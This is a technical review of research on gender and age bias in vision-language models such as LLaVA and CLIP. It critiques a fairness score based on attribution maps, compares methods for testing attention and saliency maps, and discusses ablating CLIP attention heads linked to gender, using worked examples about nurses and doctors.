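One alternative explanation is that the model can identify some groups more easily from fragments of a photograph. If one gender were easier to identify, key tokens would reveal more about that gender in every occupation, and its fairness score would always be lower. This can't be the full explanation, because the fairness-score gap in the gender table changes direction with the occupation. For the smaller LLaVA-1.6, nine of the 12 accuracy gaps favor men and three (nurses, dancers and cheerleaders) favor women. The fairness score is also higher for women in those three. These are the most informative results in the table, because a fairness score that was always higher for men would have matched the other nine.

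The nurse result also goes against what a stereotype in the gender question would produce, because female nurses have higher fairness scores than male nurses. If the model associates scrubs with women, it would say that a female nurse is a woman even when it sees only her scrubs. Her key tokens would then seem to reveal her gender, which would lower her fairness score.

The 96 matches for age and skin tone are weaker evidence than the 48 for gender, because the age and skin-tone tables give the size of each gap but not which group had the highest accuracy. If the model was most accurate for the same group in most occupations, for instance young people, then a general difference in how easily it identifies young and old people could make nearly all the fairness-score gaps positive. Listing the groups would show whether the fairness-score gap changes direction when the accuracy gap does.

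Ji and colleagues report only the 12 largest accuracy gaps out of 51 categories, so they leave out the best control, which is the occupations where accuracy is equal for men and women. If attention to sensitive features causes the accuracy gaps, those occupations should have fairness-score gaps near zero. Fairness-score gaps of 0.2 there, in either direction, would count against the explanation. The largest accuracy gaps are also the ones that chance is most likely to have exaggerated, especially for groups with few photographs.

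It is a little odd that the small groups produced no mismatches, because with two dozen older people in an occupation, chance alone should sometimes reverse a small accuracy gap. One possible reason is that both measures come from the same photographs. If one group happens to have a few blurred or awkwardly cropped pictures, its accuracy will fall and its fairness score may fall too, so the signs would agree even if the accuracy gap arose by chance.

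### What the fairness score measures

The score's scale is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues define confidence as an average of logits, the model's raw scores for words before it converts them to probabilities. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so averaging them won't generally produce a score between −1 and +1. Either the calculation includes a rescaling step, or "logits" here means something closer to probabilities. Until that is clear, we can't read a fairness-score gap of 0.2 as twice as much information about gender as a gap of 0.1.

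Ji and colleagues acknowledge that one image token can carry both information relevant to the answer and information about a sensitive feature. The cut of a uniform may show that someone is a nurse and also suggest that she is a woman. The vision encoder increases this overlap by mixing information across patches, so a token for a sleeve may reveal gender even if the sleeve doesn't. A model could therefore base its answer entirely on the uniform and still get a low fairness score. Ji and colleagues suggest that future work separate the two kinds of information within each token, instead of sorting whole tokens into key and not key.

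The number of key tokens could also affect the score, because a larger set will usually reveal more about the person, whatever the model used the tokens for. If the attribution is concentrated on a stethoscope, only a few tokens may pass the threshold. If it is spread thinly over the whole person, many more may pass, or almost none, depending on how the threshold works. Asking the gender question with the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the score depends on the number of tokens rather than on which ones were chosen.

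The analysis by Ji and colleagues also depends on whether its attribution map finds the right tokens. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of heatmap by removing the parts of an image that each one marked as important and measuring how much support for the answer remained. One of them was Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method from which Ji and colleagues' map descends. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on four test sets, where lower is better, while Xing and colleagues' own method scored between 0.29 and 0.40. The opposite test starts from a blurred image and restores the important parts, so higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.37 to 0.59 on it, and Xing and colleagues' method scored 0.81 to 0.97. Ji and colleagues' version draws on different layers and could do better,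 but it needs the same kind of test before its key tokens can be taken as what the model relied on.

They chose their layers partly because Zhang and colleagues found that information about relevant objects reaches the question's tokens in the middle layers. But that study left out most simple yes/no questions, on which the models did poorly, and only one of the six question types it kept has yes/no answers. The neutral questions about nurses and referees are all simple yes/no questions. The relevant information may move through the same layers for these questions, but that is an assumption.

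Errors in FACET's gender labels add some noise. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared the labels with the output of several image models and found that they differed for 10% to 13% of people. After a manual inspection, it estimated that about 10% of the labels were wrong. When a label is wrong, the fairness score counts the wrong answer to the gender question as correct. Errors spread evenly over the dataset would mostly make the gaps harder to detect. Label errors could create a gap only if they were more common for one gender within an occupation.

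### The reverse reading

Ji and colleagues argue that reliance on sensitive features lowers accuracy. It could also be that the model first detects no clear sign of the person's occupation, and then relies on the face because it is the most prominent feature left.

Imagine that photographs of nurses come in two kinds. In some, the person wears scrubs and a stethoscope and the occupation is obvious. In others, the person wears a plain shirt, or the crop cuts off most of the uniform. Suppose the model treats men and women exactly alike, with these invented values:

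| | Occupation clear | Occupation unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The fairness score is lower for the unclear photographs because the key tokens lie mostly on the face when there is no uniform. If the occupation is clear in 80% of the photographs of women but only 40% of those of men, recall is 0.88 for women and 0.74 for men, and the average fairness score is 0.42 for women and 0.26 for men. The accuracy gap (men minus women) is −0.14, and the fairness-score gap is −0.16.

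These numbers look just like the ones Ji and colleagues report for nurses, but in this example the difference in the photographs causes both gaps, and the model's use of the face causes none of the errors. The example also explains why the direction of the gaps changes with the occupation, as long as the photographs of male referees and female nurses are the clearer ones. The sizes of the gaps match poorly because the amounts by which an unclear photograph lowers recall and the fairness score can each vary by occupation.

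The model may respond less strongly to signs of an occupation in photographs of men, even when a person could see the occupation equally clearly in photographs of men and women. For example, it may have learned in training to recognize nurses mainly from pictures of women, so that it responds strongly to the uniforms women tend to wear and weakly to those men tend to wear. It would then rely on the face more often for men.

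The model's errors also complicate the comparison between groups. An attribution map explains one answer. If Ji and colleagues compute each map for the answer the model gave, then the group with lower recall has, by definition, a larger share of maps that explain a "no". The evidence for "no, there isn't a nurse" may be quite different from the evidence for "yes", and could plausibly include the face when there is no particular object to point to. The groups' maps could then differ simply because the model gave more wrong answers for one group. Comparing only the photographs that the model got right would remove this problem.

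There is some evidence that models rely on appearance when they have nothing better to use. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) asked five open models to predict people's occupations from photographs in FairFace, a collection of faces, choosing from 32 options and explaining each choice. They found that biased patterns of reasoning underlay differences in the predictions between groups defined by more than one attribute. However, the task gave the models little besides appearance to go on, and a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The result makes the reverse reading plausible but doesn't show that models do the same with cropped photographs of nurses.

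Both readings can be partly right. When a photograph lacks a clear sign of the occupation, the model may rely on the face instead. If it has learned to associate nurses with women, it may then answer "yes" for a woman and "no" for a man. In that case, the face contributes to the error, but only because the model had no better evidence. Ji and colleagues found signs of such associations in how the models represent the words for occupations, but their analysis doesn't connect these associations to errors on particular photographs.

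The right fix depends on why the model attends so little to the scrubs. If they are clearly visible but the model attends to the face instead, shifting its attention to the scrubs should help. If it attends little to them because it can get little information from them, shifting its attention won't help, and the remedy would be better training on how male nurses dress.

### An attention map from one hiring question

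A small case study in *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the view that models attend too much to identity. *VIGNETTE* is a test set of more than 30 million synthetic images, most of which show two people side by side, each doing something. The researchers showed a model an image of a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens, asked "Who should I hire as a chef?", and used a visualization tool to inspect the model's attention.

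On average, attention was spread evenly across the image. An overlay showed more attention on the man's face and body than on the woman's. In layer 32, a few heads (12, 25, 29 and 30) had especially high attention weights involving the word "man". Raj and colleagues take this as a sign that the model associates chefs with men.

The example is an illustration and only weak evidence. It concerns one pair of people, and swapping their positions might have changed the map. The models in this family have over a thousand heads, so searching them will nearly always find a few that attend more to one person. It is also unclear which model was used, because the caption names Llama-3.2 but the appendix names the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 for the case study.

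The question isn't neutral either. Both people are cooking, so nothing in the picture makes one of them the right answer. If the model was going to answer "man", high attention on the man could again be a result of that choice rather than its cause, just as people usually look at someone they have decided to talk about.

In other maps from the same appendix, the most influential regions weren't consistently around the face. They were around the face for a question about running and another about golf, but included equipment or clothing for basketball and spread into the background for chess. Raj and colleagues say their attention maps give "only partial insight" into which visual features drive the answers.

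### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Researchers could learn much more by changing one part of a photograph at a time than by measuring another correlation. For example, they could cover the faces in photographs of male nurses that a model misclassifies. If the faces cause the errors, the model should then classify more of the photographs correctly. If the uniforms cause them, covering the faces should make little difference. Researchers could also cover the same number of patches elsewhere in each photograph, to check whether any damage to the image changes the answer.

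Editing the face is a cleaner test than covering it because the picture still looks natural. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used real photographs from six occupations and changed only the facial features related to race and gender, leaving the clothes and background alone. This produced 480 images covering ten demographic groups. Five models were then asked to choose between two options, guess a person's social and economic position, and recommend a salary. Differences between groups persisted even though the rest of each picture was the same, and their size varied a lot from task to task.

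This shows that a face alone can change a vision-language model's answer, as Ji and colleagues' explanation requires. But the tasks involve judgements, such as estimating a salary, so the differences aren't accuracy gaps. These results don't show whether a model would recognize a male nurse as a nurse more often if an edit gave him a woman's face. Researchers could test that by adding a neutral question about the occupation to the same photographs.

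A face can even influence a task that has nothing to do with the picture. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, attached a photograph of a face to a request for a story about an imaginary person and told the model that the photograph showed the user. The stories more often featured mechanics when the user looked male and nurses when the user looked female. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference), the gender difference in the characters was 47.8 for the smaller LLaVA-1.6 and 14.5 for GPT-5. The stories had no right answer, though, so they didn't test accuracy. The photographs also had no uniform that could affect the output, as a photograph of a nurse would.

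Hirota and colleagues also point out that the objects and backgrounds in ordinary photographs vary with the people pictured. Kitchen utensils, for example, appear more often with women. This is a reason to be wary of comparing groups using FACET, which consists of ordinary photographs. Cropping removes some of the background but leaves the clothes and anything the person is holding.

Researchers can also replace a model's internal activations instead of altering the photograph. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this in a controlled way to diagnose gender bias. The method can show whether the activations affect the output, which a correlation between two scores cannot show.

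A brief search found no later version of the study by Ji and colleagues and no attempt by another team to repeat it. The study tested four related models that all use CLIP as their vision encoder, so the same pattern may not appear in models with a different encoder or training data.

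## Does where a model looks decide whether it is right?

Attending to the right part of an image helps a vision-language model, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On average, several models attend to the relevant part about as strongly when they are wrong as when they are right. Directing models' attention to that part has usually raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

The experiments behind these findings don't compare demographic groups, but they bear on Ji and colleagues' proposal that a model fails to recognize male nurses when it relies too much on the face and too little on the scrubs. That proposal can only be right if changing what the model relies on is enough to change its answer.

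### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied questions for which people had drawn a box around the part of the image that contains the answer. In their main tests, the answers are text in documents, receipts, infographics and everyday scenes. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and computed the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random patch inside the box has a higher weight than a random patch outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over all 32 layers and 0.92 over the best four (14, 15, 17 and 19).

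Ji and colleagues took their maps for the same model from layers 10 to 12, which may be a little too early to measure how the model uses the image. But the best layers could differ for their maps, which use gradients instead of attention weights.

Liu and colleagues then separated the questions that each model got right from those it got wrong. In the deeper layers, the patches inside the box received much more attention than the rest in both sets. They call this pattern in the wrong answers "seeing but not believing". Their results are averages for each layer, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers fit the pattern. If attention on the relevant patches were five times as high as elsewhere in 60% of the wrong answers, and no higher than elsewhere in the other 40%, the average ratio would still be 3.4.

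Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that discounts patches that get high attention whatever the question. They divided each patch's attention weight by its weight when the instruction was only to describe the image. They then added up these relative weights inside the box that contained the answer and divided the total by the average total for all boxes of that size in the image. The ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models tested, including LLaVA-1.5, and was similar for right and wrong answers.

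The size of the text mattered much more. The table shows percent accuracy with the image alone and with the image plus an enlarged crop of the region containing the answer.

| Answer's share of the image | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | With crop | GPT-4o | With crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 39.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 75.6 |
| 0.5% to 5% | 47.7 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| 5% or more | 50.7 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

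For LLaVA-1.5, the crop added 31 points when the text was small and 6 when it was large. The model was already attending to the right place, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of detail. A nurse's badge or stethoscope could also lack detail if it covers only one or two of the 576 patches.

Models also make errors when the detail is clear enough. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. It includes heatmaps in which Qwen2.5-VL attends to the legs but still gives a wrong or biased answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that word associations can override the image. In one of their examples, a model adds "nano receiver" to an answer about a Logitech product, probably because the two often appear together in its training text. In the same set of tests, *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found some errors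 where attention missed the relevant region and others where attention reached the region but the model described it wrongly.

### Does focused attention predict a correct answer?

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how a model's attention was distributed over an image and whether its answer was correct. The study tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, measuring how widely attention spread and how many separate clusters it formed. Across 3,090 questions, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. A sharp heatmap, which people often take as a sign that a model is reliable, therefore did not indicate a correct answer in these tests.

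A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model did better, telling right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but one trained on the model's internal vectors at a single layer reached 0.96. In LLaVA-1.5, the correct answer's score began to rise above those of the other answers only around layer 21, well after the layers where attention best matches the evidence. Much of the difference between right and wrong answers therefore seems to arise after the model has gathered information from the image.

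Attention still matters. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These figures compare masked images with complete ones, so some of the drop may come from losing that much of the image, regardless of which part. The study also measured how concentrated attention was, not whether it fell on the right object, so a model could focus sharply on the wrong thing, such as a nurse's face.

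### What highlighting the region gains

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models use the evidence better. Their method takes the attention map from the layers that best match the evidence, smooths it and darkens the rest of the image:

new brightness = (0.5 + 0.5 · e) × old brightness

where *e* is the smoothed attention at that point, from 0 to 1. A spot with no attention keeps half its brightness. The model then answers the question again with the new image.

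Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by 5.7 points on average. The smaller LLaVA-1.6 gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. Extracting its attention used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues took the highlights from Qwen2.5-VL instead, which means the gain isn't evidence that LLaVA-1.6 had found the right region itself. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

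The new prompt may have contributed too. Its instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region, could by itself produce more exact matches when the answer is a piece of text. The highlights clearly helped, though, because leaving out the smoothing step lowered the score by 5.1 points.

### Yes/no questions draw less attention to the object

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the form of a question changes how much attention goes to the relevant object. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to rewrite questions so that each had open ("What is the chair made of?"), yes/no ("Is the chair made of leather?") and multiple-choice versions. They then measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL with attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices of successive layers to trace indirect routes from the image to the answer.

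On about 10,000 questions from GQA, a general test set, the share of attention on the object being asked about was 19% with open-ended wording, about 12% with yes/no wording and about 13% with multiple choice. The difference appeared in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22. Four other models also attended less to the object when the question was yes/no or multiple choice. Gemma 3 was a partial exception, since yes/no questions could increase its attention to the image as a whole.

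The answers also changed with the form of the question. Fan and colleagues re-asked the GQA questions that each model had answered correctly in open form, this time as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Three of the models got more than 15% of them wrong in at least one of the new forms. Errors in the rewritten questions could account for a good part of this, because human raters judged 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions incorrect.

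Fan and colleagues tested whether attention caused the errors by increasing the attention weights inside the object's box to match the open version. Accuracy on GQA rose by about 1.3 points for both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On V*, a set of 300 questions about small details, it rose by 2.0 points for yes/no, which is only six answers, and 2.9 for multiple choice. Increasing attention to the whole image raised GQA accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so the location of the attention mattered more than the amount.

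They also trained eight extra tokens to add to closed questions, partly by rewarding attention similar to that in the open version. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 62.5% to 64.0%, but only to 62.6% when they trained the tokens without that reward.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the attention and accuracy rose by one to three points. But gains of that size don't establish Fan and colleagues' claim that misplaced attention is the "principal cause" of the lower accuracy.

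The finding matters for Ji and colleagues' study because its attribution maps come from yes/no questions, which probably draw the least attention to the scrubs. The study asks the same questions about men and women, so the wording can't create a difference between them on its own, but it could enlarge one. If a model responds weakly to scrubs on men, a yes/no question might reduce the scrubs' influence to almost nothing, while an open question such as "What is this person's job?" might leave enough influence for a correct answer.

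Repeating the analysis with open questions would show whether the fairness-score gaps depend on the wording. For now, those gaps describe how the models handle yes/no questions and may not apply to other uses, such as writing captions.

### Attention sinks and raw weights

Another problem with raw attention weights is the high-weight background tokens that Kang and colleagues found to have almost no effect on the answer. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Text-only models have them too, typically at punctuation marks and at the marker for the start of the text. A common explanation is that the weights in each head must add up to 1, so some tokens get weight even when none are relevant to that head.

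Sinks are recognizable from their vectors. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, two of the 4,096 components, numbers 1415 and 2533, take extreme values in these tokens. Kang and colleagues count a token *x* as a sink if

max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / RMS(x) ≥ 20

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all its components, a measure of their typical size. The same components are extreme in the marker for the start of the text, which suggests that sinks come from the language model and not from anything in the picture.

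Attention sinks can mislead a study of demographic gaps. Suppose a model is shown two photographs, and one of its attention heads puts 60% of its attention on the image in both cases.

| | Sinks | Face | Scrubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a woman | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Photograph of a man | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The weight on the man's face is twice the weight on the woman's only because the sinks absorb less attention in his photograph. The scrubs have twice the weight of the face in both photographs, so the difference between the faces is not evidence of bias. A fair comparison has to remove the sinks or, as Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues do, divide by the weights for a neutral instruction.

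Sinks could also affect Ji and colleagues' attribution maps, even though these don't use attention weights. Two channels with extreme values could dominate a token's score unless their gradients are close to zero, and a background patch might then count as a key token. Checking how many key tokens are sinks would show whether this happens.

Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the sinks' weight to other image tokens, but only in heads that already focused on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.8% to 85.9% on a test of whether objects are present. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers.

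### An older dispute about attention

Researchers had a similar argument about text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. It also found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction, which makes it hard to treat the original weights as the reason for it.

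In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four other tests. The alternative weights did poorly on one of these, a simple diagnostic, so the original weights may contain useful information that the alternatives lack. The experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, so neither side's results transfer directly to vision-language models.

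*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to find out which inputs a prediction depends on should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients, instead of attention weights.

Some gradient maps depend little on what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from a trained image classifier with maps from the same network with random weights, and from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look different in each case. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

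*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that this result depends on the images and the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the randomization test. The outcome of such a test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless or that its maps are right.

A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, judged that the debate over attention was unlikely to end soon. Later experiments have settled part of it by showing that these models need attention to use an image, but that the size of a raw attention weight is a poor guide to how much a region mattered.

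### Tests for an attribution map

*AnswerMap* (2026) runs the same tests on several kinds of map. It also introduces a method that cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the object is in it. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by that for its column.

One test greys out the eight highest-scoring of the map's 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. Another has the model point to an object and measures how often the chosen cell scores higher on the map than a random one, where chance is 0.5. The results below are for Qwen3-VL (4B). TextVQA has questions about text in photographs, and GQA has questions about objects and their relationships.

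| Map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA | Agreement with pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% | 0.82 |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% | 0.65 |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% | 0.66 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% | 0.38 |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% | 0.49 |

The random row is essential because deleting an eighth of an image changes some answers no matter which cells are deleted. A map is supported only if deleting the cells it highlights changes more answers than deleting random cells. On GQA, deleting the cells highlighted by attention changed no more answers than random deletion.

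Attention's poor result here seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.92 that Liu and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5. The studies used different models and tasks, which probably matters a lot, because attention's agreement with pointing was 0.63 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Training can also make attention more informative. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trained a component to find relevant regions. Masking the regions it attended to cut accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Researchers therefore need to test attention in the particular model they are studying.

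Swapping the image is a further check. When *AnswerMap* computed its map from another photograph, agreement with the original pointing fell to chance, as it should if the map depends on the image and not just on the question. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention heads. It blocks a set of heads from drawing on the image, once with a picture that shows the right answer and once with an unrelated picture, and subtracts:

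score = drop in the answer's probability (matching picture) − drop (unrelated picture)

The heads it had picked out scored 0.125, while control sets, including random sets of 200 or 400 heads, scored between −0.001 and 0.025.

Agreement between different methods is weaker evidence than deletion, because methods that use the same gradients can share the same mistakes. Deletion can also mislead when an image contains more than one sufficient clue. If a model can recognize a nurse from either the scrubs or the stethoscope, deleting either one alone doesn't change its answer, so both appear irrelevant.

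Most of these tests also start from correct answers and count how many become wrong. Ji and colleagues' explanation is about errors, so testing it requires starting from wrong answers and counting how many become right. This also requires a random control, because otherwise every correction would seem to be due to the region shown. When *AnswerMap* gave the model an enlarged crop of its map's region, 21 of the model's 42 wrong answers on TextVQA became right (50%), but a random crop corrected 16 (38%).

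### What the demographic studies have tested

Ji and colleagues' fairness score includes a step that resembles a deletion test, but it doesn't repeat the question about the nurse with only the key tokens, so it can't show whether the answer depended on those tokens.

The study that edited only the faces in real photographs comes closest to a swap test, but it did not include a neutral question about the person's occupation.

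Other demographic studies intervene inside the model instead of on the image. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) neutralizes individual attention heads and compares the effect with that of neutralizing random heads from the same layers. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* replaces activations layer by layer. *ViD* (2026) compares five patterns of attention on 5,000 gender-balanced samples from FACET. These experiments can show that a component or a pattern of attention affects gender bias, but they can't show that a model fails to recognize a male nurse because it relies on his face instead of his scrubs.

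## Which internal components carry demographic information?

In one version of CLIP, a single attention head in the last layer strongly affects how the model classifies doctors. When researchers neutralized it, the share of female doctors the model classified correctly nearly doubled. But neutralizing it along with three other heads made the model worse at recognizing nurses. The researchers found no comparable head for age, and LLaVA doesn't use the layer that contains this one.

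Studies of other vision-language models disagree about whether gender bias comes mainly from the image side or the language side. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers changed different inputs. One team removed people from the photographs, while another swapped "male" and "female" in the question.

These studies intervene on a component and measure how the output changes. This is stronger evidence than finding gender information in the component, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

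### Splitting CLIP's output into contributions

CLIP classifies a photograph by converting each class name into a vector and choosing the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. The image vector comes from the class token, an extra token that the encoder adds to the patches to gather information from the whole picture.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to split this vector into parts. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from layers, heads and patches. The contribution of one head is

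c = Σ_i P · (α_i · W · z_i)

where z_i is the vector for token *i* when it enters the layer, α_i is the attention weight from the class token to that token, W is a matrix that determines what the head copies, and P converts the result to the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. Since the result is in that shared space, researchers can compare a head's contribution with words. Gandelsman and colleagues found one head that mostly distinguished colors, another that tracked the number of objects and another that picked up letters of the alphabet.

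They measured how much each component mattered with mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images. The component then contributes the same thing to every image, so it can't help tell them apart. Setting the contribution to zero would be cruder because it would also remove this average and shift every score.

This invented example uses a photograph of a female doctor. Each number is the amount one part of the encoder adds to the score for "doctor" or "nurse".

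| | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Head that responds to clothes | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Head that responds to gender | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Total after mean ablation of the gender head | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The model first chooses "nurse". Averaged over all photographs, the gender head adds 0.3 to "doctor" and 0.2 to "nurse". When these averages replace its original contributions of 0.1 and 0.6, the model chooses "doctor".

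In the real models, most of the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers. On a standard test of object recognition, ablating all the feed-forward networks at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14, the size of CLIP that LLaVA uses, only from 75.25% to 74.12%. But the method measures only what a component adds directly to the final vector, so if an early layer detects that someone is a woman and a later layer passes this on, the method attributes the whole contribution to the later layer.

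### The search for gender heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (March 2026), Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues applied this method to 25,416 FACET photographs from 42 classes. They left out ten classes, such as patient, student and skateboarder, which they describe as "prediction sinks". Their version of ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total.

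They ranked the heads by comparing them with text. For each occupation and each demographic group, they averaged the vectors of five phrases, such as "woman", "feminine face" and "she" for women. They then averaged each head's contribution over all photographs of an occupation and compared the result with the vectors for that occupation and for each demographic group. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, its average contribution was clearly closer to one demographic group than to the next closest, and was also somewhat similar to the occupation.

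Two thresholds determined what counted as "clearly" and "some". Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of values, ablated the heads that each pair selected, and kept the pair that reduced gender bias most without lowering accuracy. That pair selected four heads: two in layer 21, one in layer 22, and head 4 of layer 23, called L23H4. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

In a control test, ablating ten random sets of four heads from the same layers had almost no effect on gender bias, which shows that the four selected heads are unusual. However, the search chose those heads using the same photographs and bias measure as the final test, a problem the control doesn't fully solve. Repeating the ablation on new photographs would show how much of the improvement carries over.

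A separate procedure provides some independent support for L23H4. For each head, it selected from 3,545 texts the ones that best explained how the head's output varied between photographs. The texts chosen for L23H4 included "A photo of a woman".

### Cramér's V, the measure of bias

Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which describes how strongly two categories are related. Take all the photographs of doctors and count how often the model predicts each occupation for men and for women. The calculation compares these counts with the ones expected if gender made no difference:

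χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of photographs. This is the form for two genders; the general formula also divides by the smaller of the number of groups and the number of predicted classes, minus one. V is 0 if the predictions are distributed identically for men and women, and 1 if gender and prediction are perfectly related.

Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 male doctors as doctors and 40 as nurses, while for 100 female doctors the numbers are reversed. Without a gender difference, each of the four counts would be 50. Each count differs from 50 by 10, so χ² is 4 × 100/50 = 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

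V differs from an accuracy gap because it also depends on which mistakes the model makes. If a model recognized half the doctors of each gender but mistook the other women for nurses and the other men for repairmen, it would have no accuracy gap and a V of about 0.71.

Before ablation, gender made a statistically significant difference to the predictions in 19 of the 42 occupations. Ablating the four heads lowered the overall V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating the random heads instead left V at 0.381 on average, and accuracy was 64.16%.

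The overall V of 0.381 is difficult to interpret, and the results for individual occupations are clearer. The search used an average over the occupations with significant gender differences, but 0.381 can't be that average, because only two occupations have a V above 0.3. It may come from a single table of all the photographs. In that case even a perfect model would have a V above zero, because the men and women in FACET have different occupations.

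### Doctors, craftsmen and nurses

The test included 180 male and 179 female doctors. The table shows the percentage that the model labelled as doctors and as nurses.

| Heads ablated | Men as doctors | Men as nurses | Women as doctors | Women as nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| L23H4 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| All four | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

Ablating head L23H4 raised the number of female doctors classified correctly from 24 to 47. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 23.8 points to 12.0, and to 8.7 with all four heads ablated. Most of the improvement therefore came from L23H4. Men's accuracy barely changed. The model still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

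For craftsmen, the gap closed partly because the model got worse at recognizing men. Ablating L23H4 raised accuracy for women from 31.6% to 39.2% but lowered it for men from 41.5% to 38.6%. This class had far more men than women, so the model correctly classified about 12 more women and about 17 fewer men.

Ablating all four heads reduced accuracy most for nurses, by 5.4 points overall. The unmodified model recognized 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses, a gap in the same direction as the one Wu and colleagues found in vision-language models. It mistook 20.1% of the men and 3.1% of the women for doctors.

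The losses for nurses and the gains for doctors probably have the same cause. A signal that someone is a woman raises the score for "nurse", which makes the model more accurate for female nurses and less accurate for female doctors. The results by gender after ablation cover doctors and craftsmen but not nurses, so they don't show whether male nurses benefited. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

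Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. Ablation replaces a head's entire output, including any useful information about clothes or tools, and can leave the model biased in a different direction.

### Age has no comparable head

The search for age heads selected three. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads gave an average of 0.226.

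The gap in recognition between young and older people was largest for security guards. The model recognized 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, although the test included only 29 older guards. Ablating the three heads did not change the result for older guards, and V rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247.

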